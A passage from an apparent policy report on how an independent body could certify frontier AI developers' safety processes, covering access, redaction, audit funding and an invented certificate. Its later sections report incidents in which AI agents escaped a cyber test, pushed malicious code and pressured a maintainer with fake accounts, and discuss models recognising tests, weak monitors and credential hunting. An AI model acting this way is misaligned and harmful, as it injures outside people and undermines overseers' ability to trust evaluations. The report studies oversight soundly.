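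| Response to failure | No delays | Certain actions wait until a few key areas comply | Certain actions wait until more key areas comply |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

Homewood and colleagues think leading developers could manage either of the first two designs in a first review. But the minimalist design would be nearly useless to outsiders. Larkfield could pay a firm to read its organisation charts, then announce that a review had happened without giving the result. A certificate would need at least the middle design, and certifying Larkfield's monitoring claim would also require system logs.

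The certifier cannot delay a release itself, but it can require Larkfield to specify in advance which actions Larkfield will delay after a failed review, and it can withdraw the certificate if Larkfield goes ahead with them anyway.

### What if the framework is weak?

The main objection to compliance reviews is that a company can fully comply with a framework that commits it to very little. Homewood and colleagues accept that vague commitments could turn a review into box-ticking. They quote a clause under which Anthropic "may" seek outside expert input before final decisions, which the company would satisfy whether or not it asked anyone. Certification could even weaken frameworks, because a developer that wants a certificate has a reason to promise only what it can easily deliver.

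One reply is that outsiders can judge a published framework for themselves but need a compliance review to learn whether the company follows it. This answer works well for experts with time to read the framework, but less well for a customer who sees only the certificate.

Reviewers can also list every commitment they found too vague to test. Homewood and colleagues recommend replacing these with "if-then" commitments, which specify what would trigger an action. A company that refused to make the change would be embarrassed by the same list on its next certificate.

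Neither reply deals with a framework that is clear but inadequate. If Larkfield promised to stop a release only when its test failed five times in a row, an auditor could easily check whether it kept the promise, but the promise would still be inadequate. ARI proposes assessing separately whether a developer follows its framework and whether the framework meets minimum federal standards. Accredited private firms could eventually help with the first assessment, but the second would always stay with the government because it involves public policy decisions.

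An international certifier has no federal standards to apply, so it would need to publish its own minimum standards. It could adopt ARI's rule that technical requirements may change as the science improves, but each new round of standards must keep safety margins at least as high as the last. If a company weakens its framework, the certifier should also refuse to renew its certificate unless the company can show that the change does not make people less safe.

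Developers should contribute to this minimum because they know the technology best, but they should not write it. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) shows how much judgement developers' criteria can involve. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's dangerous capabilities, it counted refusals as successes, assuming the model could have done the task. This risks overstating the model's abilities in order to avoid missing one. OpenAI also found that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but released the model anyway, treating its alignment as the main safeguard.

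Martino Lena thinks both decisions may be defensible, but wants regulators to keep a public list of the points where developers make such choices, so that each company has to explain its own. A certifier could do the same without legal powers. This would suit the many questions on which experts don't yet agree, because the certifier could require an explanation without deciding the right answer.

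### Access and redaction

The access clause should name the documents, systems and staff that auditors may see, and what is off limits. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is a useful precedent. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They may not see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. A process certifier could accept the same limits for most purposes, but it might need customer data to check how a company monitors public use.

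Auditors also need to speak to staff in private. Homewood and colleagues warn that employees may hold back because they fear retaliation, have a financial interest in a launch, or worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement. The mandate should therefore require Larkfield to tell its staff in writing that they may answer the auditors' questions.

Developers have reason to worry about security too. Homewood and colleagues cite research that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Auditors can reduce the risk by working on the company's premises, using its devices and logging every file they open.

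Publication is harder to agree on, because the facts that matter most to a risk assessment may also be trade secrets. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Under the terms Anthropic announced in October 2026, it cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may question these redactions in public without revealing what they conceal. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers still need the company's approval to publish. A certifier should not accept that condition, because it would let a company suppress every unfavourable result.

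METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, offers a practical way to judge redactions. METR read the full report and considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were right, whether the redactions fairly balanced those reasons against the public's interest, and whether the missing text affected any of METR's substantive disagreements. It found that Anthropic had labelled one of the five redactions as intellectual property when the passage was only commercially sensitive. It also thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little harm, but the redacted material had little influence on its conclusions.

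The last test matters most for a certificate. If seeing the missing text would change a reader's view, the certifier should narrow its conclusion until the text would no longer do so, or refuse the certificate.

### The form of the conclusion

A pass or fail verdict is easy to understand but leaves out important detail. METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report judged separately whether Anthropic had supplied enough information, whether its reasoning was rigorous, and whether METR agreed with the claim. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible, but it found significant problems with the reasoning. It also said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A "pass" would have left out both the weak reasoning and the extra evidence that made up for it.

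The process certifier can use a similar form. For each procedure, the certifier should report whether a written rule exists, whether the evidence shows that staff follow it, and how many exceptions the auditors found. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators also specify the purpose of an evaluation, the risks it tests for and the contexts to which its results apply. These details would prevent Larkfield from using a finding about its internal agents to advertise a customer product.

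The mandate should also rule out "safe" and "aligned" as conclusions.

### Corrections, suspension and appeal

Developers should be able to correct factual errors before publication. Their corrections also help auditors, though they don't always make the company look better. Anthropic told METR privately that one of its own experiments had methodological problems and probably overstated Opus 4.6's ability to carry out suspicious tasks unnoticed. METR became slightly less worried about that ability, but more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

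A company could use corrections to negotiate the conclusion. During an earlier pilot, METR (2025) and Anthropic exchanged drafts, and both the company's report and METR's review went through several revisions. A reader of the final versions could easily miss what the two had disagreed about. METR handled this quite well in later reviews. The Opus 4.6 review marks issues that the two resolved in private correspondence, and when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's analysis of the risks from automated research, it published its original and updated reviews, with an appendix on the differences.

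A certifier could give Larkfield ten working days to challenge facts in the draft, keep a record of every change, and print the company's reply beside the finding. Brundage and colleagues recommend arbitration for disputes that remain, as long as it does not hold up the whole audit.

The mandate also needs a fast way to suspend a certificate, because the public may rely on it while it remains in force, but the company could lose customers if the suspension is a mistake. ARI proposes emergency government orders that take effect at once but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend them. A certifier could adapt this by allowing its lead auditor to suspend a certificate for ten days. The suspension would then end unless a panel that had no part in the original decision confirmed it.

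Larkfield could appeal to the same kind of panel if the certifier refused or withdrew its certificate. It should have to show that the auditors got the facts wrong or misapplied the criteria, rather than argue that the criteria are too strict.

### A body that does not certify safety

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much narrower mandate. It calls on developers, and on organisations that fund, regulate or use frontier AI, to answer three questions in public. Who inside the organisation can say no, and who answers for saying yes? Who outside checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

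An answer would have to include a named person, a date, a number that somebody else can measure, and a stop that the organisation has used or tested under independent observation. An organisation that has neither used nor tested a stop may say so. Larkfield could answer part of the first question by writing that Ines Moreau has had the authority to stop any public release since 2 March 2026, that she has reviewed five releases, and that she stopped one in July. Writing "Our safety committee reviews every release carefully" would not be enough.

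A small independent body would judge whether each response met these requirements and publish its reasons. Under the proposal's term sheet, it could not inspect model weights, certify safety, or issue ratings or certificates of any kind. The body would have five to seven named members from fields such as AI safety research, public health, investment and law, with no seat for any laboratory or fund it judges. Members would serve fixed three-year terms, and only a majority of the other members could remove a member.

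Organisations would see each judgement before publication, and the body would print their responses unchanged. It would publish its first judgements within eight weeks of the deadline for answers, update them every six months, and issue emergency statements after an incident or the use of a stop. The body would also track how long each laboratory took to build a new generation of system and how long an independent team took to check it.

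Rosenbacke and colleagues compare the body to Sweden's Lagrådet, a council of senior judges that gives public opinions on proposed laws. The council cannot stop a bill, but a government that ignores its advice must do so openly. Three of the researchers disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they may benefit from demand for it.

Under the narrow mandate, the body could start with a handful of people and would need no access to trade secrets, and its certification would be harder to mistake for a guarantee of safety. Naming a person also makes it harder for a company to blame a committee after something goes wrong.

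But the body would judge answers without necessarily checking that they were true. The term sheet gives it no right to inspect records or interview staff, so a false number might go unnoticed until a journalist or employee exposed it. A truthful answer could also describe a bad arrangement. Larkfield would meet the requirements if it named a person and a date, reported that this person had stopped no releases, and admitted that nobody had ever tested the stop. The public would learn something important from that answer, but anyone who read only that it had qualified might assume the arrangement was good. Rosenbacke and colleagues themselves expect the market to take the exercise as a sign that somebody is handling the problem.

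A certifier with a broad mandate, such as one for the company-wide audits that Brundage and colleagues propose, could find an unmonitored model or a neglected security weakness. But it would need far more experts and access, and a developer could refuse the parts it disliked. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that exceptions in an access contract may grow until they cover what matters most. A certifier with a broad mandate and many exceptions could be less informative than one with a narrow mandate, because its mandate would imply a wider review than its auditors had carried out.

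A certifier should probably start with a narrow mandate and the right to check records. It would cover a few procedures, such as monitoring agents, stopping releases and reporting incidents. For each, it would require a named person, a date, a number and a tested stop, and its auditors would check these against logs and interviews. The certifier could add procedures once it had shown that it could assess the first ones well.

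### When a certificate expires

A fixed expiry date is necessary but not enough. Suppose Larkfield has a one-in-ten chance each month of making an important change that nobody reports. The chance that it has made no such change is about 73% three months after the audit and about 28% after a year.

A certificate therefore also needs validity conditions, as in live certification. In its sabotage report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic identified claims that had to remain true for its assessment to apply to later models. METR wanted to add the claim that no other major AI developer was using a Claude model at scale, because safeguards might be weaker there. A change outside the company that holds a certificate can therefore make it outdated.

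Some events, such as the introduction of a new model, should reopen the certificate immediately. Larkfield's procedures may stay the same, but its monitor may not work as well on a more capable system. METR thought the changes between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 might be large enough that the older model's behaviour offered no strong assurance about the newer one. The certifier could keep its finding about procedure in force while suspending any finding about the monitor's performance.

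New permissions should also prompt a review. An agent that could only read files poses different risks once it can send email or change production code, even if the model is identical. The certificate should specify which permissions require a review, so that developers don't need one after every minor update.

A serious incident should also reopen a developer's certification, and the deadline for reporting it should run from the first sign of trouble. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic from agents in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. If a company only had to report incidents it fully understood, its certificate could have stayed in force for those two months. ARI would also let whistleblower reports trigger an examination. A certifier could do the same by contract if the company promised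 not to punish whistleblowers.

Between these events, Brundage and colleagues recommend checking things about as often as they change. Governance might need a detailed review once or twice a year, while software settings need continuous automated monitoring. Larkfield could send the certifier a daily count of registered agents, a count of those sending logs, and a code that changes whenever someone edits the monitor's settings. The certifier could then spot a sudden gap between the two counts without learning what the agents were working on. However, Larkfield would still control the computers that produced the counts.

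Another weakness of regular reviews is that staff may behave better when they know one is coming. Homewood and colleagues note that this can be useful if a review coincides with a major release, because people take extra care when the risk is highest. For routine checks, auditors should choose the dates themselves.

### A specimen certificate

Under a mandate like this, Larkfield's certificate could fit on one page. All the details are invented.

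| Certificate of process | Larkfield: agent monitoring and release control |
|---|---|
| Finding | Larkfield has written procedures for monitoring the agents on its internal register and for stopping a public release if the Harbour test fails. It followed them in the cases examined, apart from the exceptions below. |
| This is not a finding that | Larkfield's models or agents are safe, or that its monitor recognises sabotage. |
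| Assurance level | AAL-2, moderate. The auditors assumed that Larkfield was not trying to deceive them. |
| Period examined | 1 June to 30 September 2026 |
| Criteria | The certifier's minimum criteria, version 1, and Larkfield's safety framework, version 3. One commitment, to review permissions "regularly", was too vague to test. |
| Evidence seen | Register of 1,240 agents; three weeks of logs for 200 agents, with agents and weeks chosen by the auditors; records of all five public releases; 18 private staff interviews; a stop drill observed on 9 September |
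| Exceptions | Three of the 200 agents sent no logs for up to nine hours. Staff read four of 90 serious alerts after the 24-hour limit. |
| Authority to stop a release | Ines Moreau, since 2 March 2026. She stopped one release in July after a failed test and allowed it 12 days later, after a pass. |
| Exclusions | Unregistered agents; agents running on other companies' models; internal use of a model before the Harbour test; the difficulty of that test; theft of model weights |
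| Redactions | The monitor's detection rules, for security. The auditors saw them and consider the redaction justified. It does not affect the finding. |
| Larkfield's reply | "We fixed the logging fault on 14 August." |
| Valid | 1 November 2026 to 30 April 2027, while framework version 3 remains in force and Larkfield sends daily monitoring counts |
| Events that reopen it | A new model; permission for agents to change production code or send messages outside the company; first signs of a serious incident; a change to the Harbour test or its pass mark; a new holder of the authority to stop releases |
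| Use of the mark | Only with the assurance level and a link to this page |

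## Can outsiders assess frontier developers' processes well enough today?

In the invented Larkfield certificate, the auditors chose which logs to read and interviewed 18 employees in private. In 2026, outside assessors had fairly close to that level of access at Anthropic and considerably less at OpenAI. Much of the evidence they saw was never made public. In the year's best-documented incident, outsiders had full transcripts but still disagreed with the developer about how to interpret newer models' better behaviour.

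### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why the company embedded six METR employees as assessors, with access close to that of its own staff. Some safety evidence is too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish, so Anthropic shows it to outsiders and lets them publish their conclusions. Evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally.

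Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. The company withholds model architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but it may share some of it when the stakes justify it. METR's other researchers cannot see the embedded team's work, even if they collaborate with Anthropic on something else.

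Other evaluators get less access. Reuters reports that SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest access tier, is reviewing only the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. A statement that "independent evaluators" have examined Anthropic could therefore refer to very different amounts of scrutiny.

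Even at the highest tier, readers may not see the most informative evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It reports that METR's staff could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. In response, METR sensibly published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

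METR also notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on points where another expert might disagree. This should be less of a problem for a process certificate, because auditors could publish how many logs they checked and what exceptions they found while revealing very little to competitors.

### OpenAI's four agreements

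Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what assessors may receive, depending on their task. The list includes source code, training data, monitoring systems, checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) and discussions with the engineers responsible.

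The terms differ a good deal between assessors, as the extracts in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* show.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they may speak to |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | Narrower than METR's own proposal; a broader review of monitoring still needs agreement on its scope |
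| Transluce | The quality and coverage of alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training | Six weeks; no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

The rules on talking to staff are the weakest part. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee worried about retaliation would be unwise to get in touch. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, also pointed out that assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet,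 that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

Apollo's publication terms are better. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. A certifier could copy that last rule to report that a developer declined to confirm something without revealing the information itself.

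Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that in a truly independent investigation, OpenAI would not decide much of what assessors investigate or set different terms for each of them. That is a fair objection to the word "independent", but narrow studies can still be useful. For example, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring of its agents during a three-week pilot in the summer.

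The public learned only part of what that pilot found. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the evaluators published a broad summary and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed every vulnerability affecting its safeguards in use, but they had not verified this, as a certifier would need to do.

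The most important gap for process certification, which thezvi identifies, is that none of the four assessors has the task of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. They will study models, tests and monitors, but nobody will examine the records of past releases to see whether the company stopped when its rules required it to. The November agreements therefore show that OpenAI has not yet asked anyone to do this job, but they provide little evidence about whether outsiders could do it.

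### Access for a government tester

A company that voluntarily grants access to one model can also withhold it for the next. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) regularly tests frontier models before release, but eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that AISI did not get to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. Part of the reason may be that Anthropic had paused some external cyber evaluations after the summer's incidents while it tightened containment and monitoring.

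AISI later included Mythos 5.1 in its own experiments and tested Mythos 5.2 before release, but in the meantime users had Mythos 5.1 without the institute's view of it. A certifier in the same position should at least note the refusal on the certificate.

### The July 2026 incident

Anthropic had good reason to review how outsiders tested its models. Shivam reports in *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test* that AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models between 25 and 28 July. The institute gave the agents internet access and switched off the safeguards that normally block misuse, to measure their full ability. In ten of the runs, agents left the exercise and acted against real people or organisations. Shivam counts 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

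Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs as part of the incident. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. A human reviewer rejected the code. AISI (2026) found no real-world harm but called it a serious incident.

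OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face was one of several such incidents that year. Models from Meta and Google also reached real outside systems, and Anthropic found four cases in tests that a partner had built for it. California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, says the breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro.

AISI and Anthropic then each replayed the July attack to find out why Mythos 5 had done it and whether other models would do the same. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) describes AISI's method. AISI stopped the transcript just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and produced the kind of summary that lets a model continue a long task. It then added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise.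 A simulator without internet access supplied the results of the model's next actions. Each model went through 225 trials, 25 at each of nine levels of added information.

Mythos 5 continued the attack in every trial that included all 16 additions. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, it usually answered that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. After they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 trials. Claude Opus 5.5 never continued the attack.

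In its replay, Anthropic tested something slightly different, which was whether a model would begin the attack from a particular point in the transcript. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 did so in 83% of runs, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

A replay of one transcript can't show how common the behaviour is, so AISI also built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. The model started each challenge with a summary of failed attempts to solve it. The researchers counted how often the model then tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and analysed its reasoning when it did not.

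| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
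| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Both models had a rate of zero, but for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong, and GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it wouldn't work. A certificate that reported only the rate would make them look equally safe.

### Two readings of the lower rates

Both organisations found that newer Claude models attacked far less than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) explains that they disagree about whether this is due to better training or greater awareness of being evaluated.

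Anthropic had already made a case for training in September, in an analysis of its own incidents, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company says that biased reasoning, the tendency Mythos 5 showed to talk itself into an attack, has declined across its production models. It suggests that changes to its training environments are responsible, and offers some evidence.

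AISI is more cautious. In its 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of trials, while the newer Claude models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot confidently attribute the newer models' lower attack rates to better alignment, because these models may simply be better at spotting this kind of test and behaving well in it. AISI does not claim that this fully explains the difference, and acknowledges that it lacks information on how Anthropic trained the models.

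Anthropic has that information, but it also sells the models. eWeek reports that a separate Anthropic simulation found severely harmful actions in about 30% of Mythos 5.1's runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. The improvement is probably real, though nobody can yet say how large it would be in ordinary use. In AISI's scenarios, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.3%. The two Mythos 5.1 figures don't contradict each other, because the tests measured different things, but an outsider who saw only one would get a badly incomplete picture.

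### Models that recognise a test

AISI uses the term "evaluation awareness" for models recognising that they are being evaluated and changing their behaviour as a result. This weakens outcome evidence, because good results may show only how a model behaves when it recognises an evaluation.

The problem is growing. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, though it was not necessarily sure. But a model may also suspect a test without writing the suspicion down. Mythos 5 rarely mentioned a test while working, but when AISI asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers identified a test of alignment.

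Suppose Larkfield runs 300 tests and its model never misbehaves. By a standard rule of thumb, Larkfield could be 95% confident that the true rate of misbehaviour is below about 1%. But if the model recognised 96% of them as tests and would have behaved well in those regardless, only the other 12 provide any information. Those 12 results show only that the rate is probably below about 25%, and even that assumes the 12 tests resemble real use.

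Models can also make the opposite mistake of taking something real for a simulation, which affects how to interpret bad results. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of AISI's trials that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate may overstate how often it would attack on the real internet. But in July, Mythos 5 called a real person simulated and went ahead with its attack. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the model's reasons for thinking something was simulated were often poor. For example, it frequently argued that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers' projects have one too. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model says that nothing is real.

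Good results are therefore much less informative, though bad ones keep most of their value. In an earlier AISI study, neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. AISI called this encouraging but could not rule out that the models behaved differently because they knew they were being tested. It had already built a tool that makes tests more realistic by imitating a coding agent's work inside an AI company. More realistic tests should help for a while, but more capable models may learn to recognise them too.

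### The case for certifying how developers weigh evidence

If experts with full transcripts cannot agree on what a low attack rate means, a certifier should be wary of basing a finding on one. It could more safely certify how the developer gathered and weighed its evidence.

The certifier might require Larkfield to publish, beside every rate of misbehaviour, how often the model suspected it was being tested and why it held back. It could also check that Larkfield recorded, before testing, which results would stop the release, and that someone outside the launch team reviewed the release decision. AISI and Anthropic could agree on whether a company had done all this while disagreeing about Mythos 5.1. The certificate would be modest, but a later discovery about the model would be unlikely to prove it false.

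### An audit that gave no warning

Anthropic's own incidents are the best argument against relying on such a certificate. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. In September, the company reported a fourth case and now treated the behaviour as a serious failure of alignment. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* presents the September assessment as a correction of the July diagnosis, based on rerunning parts of the transcripts and examining the models' internal activity.

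Another cause was a misconfiguration that connected Claude to the open internet, although Claude had been told in the partner's tests that it was in a simulation without internet access. This explains how the models reached real systems, but not why they kept going when they saw signs that the systems were real.

Anthropic had audited its models before release, but by its own account the auditing ["did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present"]. Because the link between process and outcome was weak, a certificate accurately stating that Anthropic carries out alignment audits before release would have misled anyone who took it as a sign that Mythos 5 would stay within bounds.

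A certifier could respond by testing the audit itself. Mythos 5's faults are now well documented, so a developer's audit team could examine it, or a model trained to behave like it, without being told which model it was. If the team missed the problem, the procedure would fail the test. A pass would be much better evidence than a record that an audit took place, but it would show only that the audit catches a known kind of failure, and the next model may fail differently.

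A certifier could also look at how a company responds to early warnings. According to noze, Anthropic says it had already documented Claude Fable 5 rationalising price-fixing and Mythos Preview hunting for users' credentials. An auditor could ask who received those findings, what they decided and whether anyone changed the release plan, without having to judge what goes on inside the model.

Anthropic's discovery of its fourth incident is some evidence that outside scrutiny helps. The company's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that staff came across in August while assembling material for METR. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged. It reports that this search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

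Finding all four is limited evidence that the search is reliable, since a search that misses half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16. A certifier could test the search better by planting several dozen realistic fake incidents and counting how many it finds.

Monitoring raises a similar difficulty. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic concluded its own monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in one of the company's incidents, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look acceptable. Larkfield's staff could read every serious alert within 24 hours, as their procedure requires, and still miss similar behaviour because the monitor raised no alert about it.

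### Are there enough assessors?

Assessing developers' processes requires people who know how AI evaluations go wrong, and there do not seem to be many. METR alone has staff inside Anthropic, an agreement with OpenAI and a role in the Hugging Face investigation, and AISI is sharing the July transcripts with it for an independent review. An international certifier would compete for the same people, many of whom already depend on developers for access or money.

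Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, who argues that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory. Krell expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators station inside large banks, but Krell points out that banks get whole teams with rotating staff and decades of experience.

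The Hugging Face investigation suggests Krell has a point. According to Mother Jones, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". A certifier that used AI to read a developer's logs would have the same problem and would need people to recheck a sample of the results.

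If ten developers each needed a team of six, the certifier would need 60 embedded specialists, and confidentiality rules like Anthropic's would make it hard to move them between companies. A narrow process certificate would need fewer specialists, because experienced auditors from other industries could compare Larkfield's register with its logs, check release records and interview staff. Specialists would still have to judge whether the named test is any good and whether the monitor works. A certifier could probably staff the narrow version now, at least for a few developers, but it could not staff company-wide audits of every developer.

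Accreditation could help the supply of assessors grow, because a developer or certifier could use a new firm without investigating its competence from scratch. Singapore has a scheme to accredit AI testers. Extending that idea to firms that assess frontier developers would be difficult for now. An accreditation body needs requirements to assess a firm against, and, as OpenAI says, embedded evaluations have no agreed standards. The body would also need its own experts.

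An accreditation body could require candidate firms to take a blind trial. Each firm would examine a model with a known fault and a set of company records with known gaps, and the body would publish how many of these problems each firm found. If a firm reliably spotted missing logs but overlooked a deceptive model, the body could accredit it to review records but not to evaluate models.

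## Who should choose and pay the assessors?

An assessor that passes a blind trial has shown that it can find problems, but it may still have reasons not to report them. Companies usually choose and pay the firms that certify them. Reuters reports that AI developers will also hire their own external auditors under their accord with the White House.

### How the fee affects the findings

Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, asks three firms to bid for its audit, and one of them gave two clients failing assessments last year. Larkfield can hire one of the other two without bribing anybody, and all three firms will conclude that they'll get more work if they pass their clients.

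The winning firm then finds that three of 200 agents sent no logs for several hours. It could treat this as a minor exception or as grounds for refusing the certificate. If the contract is worth $1 million a year, the auditors have a reason to call the gap minor, and they may not notice that the money has influenced them. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites psychological research suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

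Narrowing the scope is harder to detect than a false finding. Larkfield might ask the firm to leave out the agents in its research division because their logs are sensitive. The audit becomes cheaper and quicker, and every sentence in the report is true. Someone who rechecks the logs could expose a false finding, but would find nothing wrong with a report that never covered the research division.

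Credit rating agencies have the same conflict when the company that issues a bond pays for its rating. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, call this the closest analogy to AI companies funding their own evaluators, and note that it undermined public trust during the 2008 financial crisis. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 comparison of an agency paid by issuers and one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

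### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that a different arrangement can work comes from factories in Gujarat, India. In 1996 the state's High Court introduced yearly environmental audits for plants with high pollution potential. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, which visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and smoke, and reported to the plant and the state regulator.

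Under the scheme, an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed inaccurate reports. Despite these sensible rules, plants, auditors and the regulator all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably skipping measurements.

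For two years, Duflo and colleagues barred 233 randomly chosen plants from choosing their own auditors and left another 240 under the old rules. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of the 233 plants and paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

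Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but repeat checks found that 59% did. About 73% of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat measurements. The auditors seem to have invented results that would pass without attracting attention.

Across all the pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old rules falsely showed compliance. The new rules cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the reform didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

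About six months after the last audits, the plants under the new rules also polluted less than the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group inflate the estimate, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the highest readings.

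The experiment cannot show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced most of them together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing.

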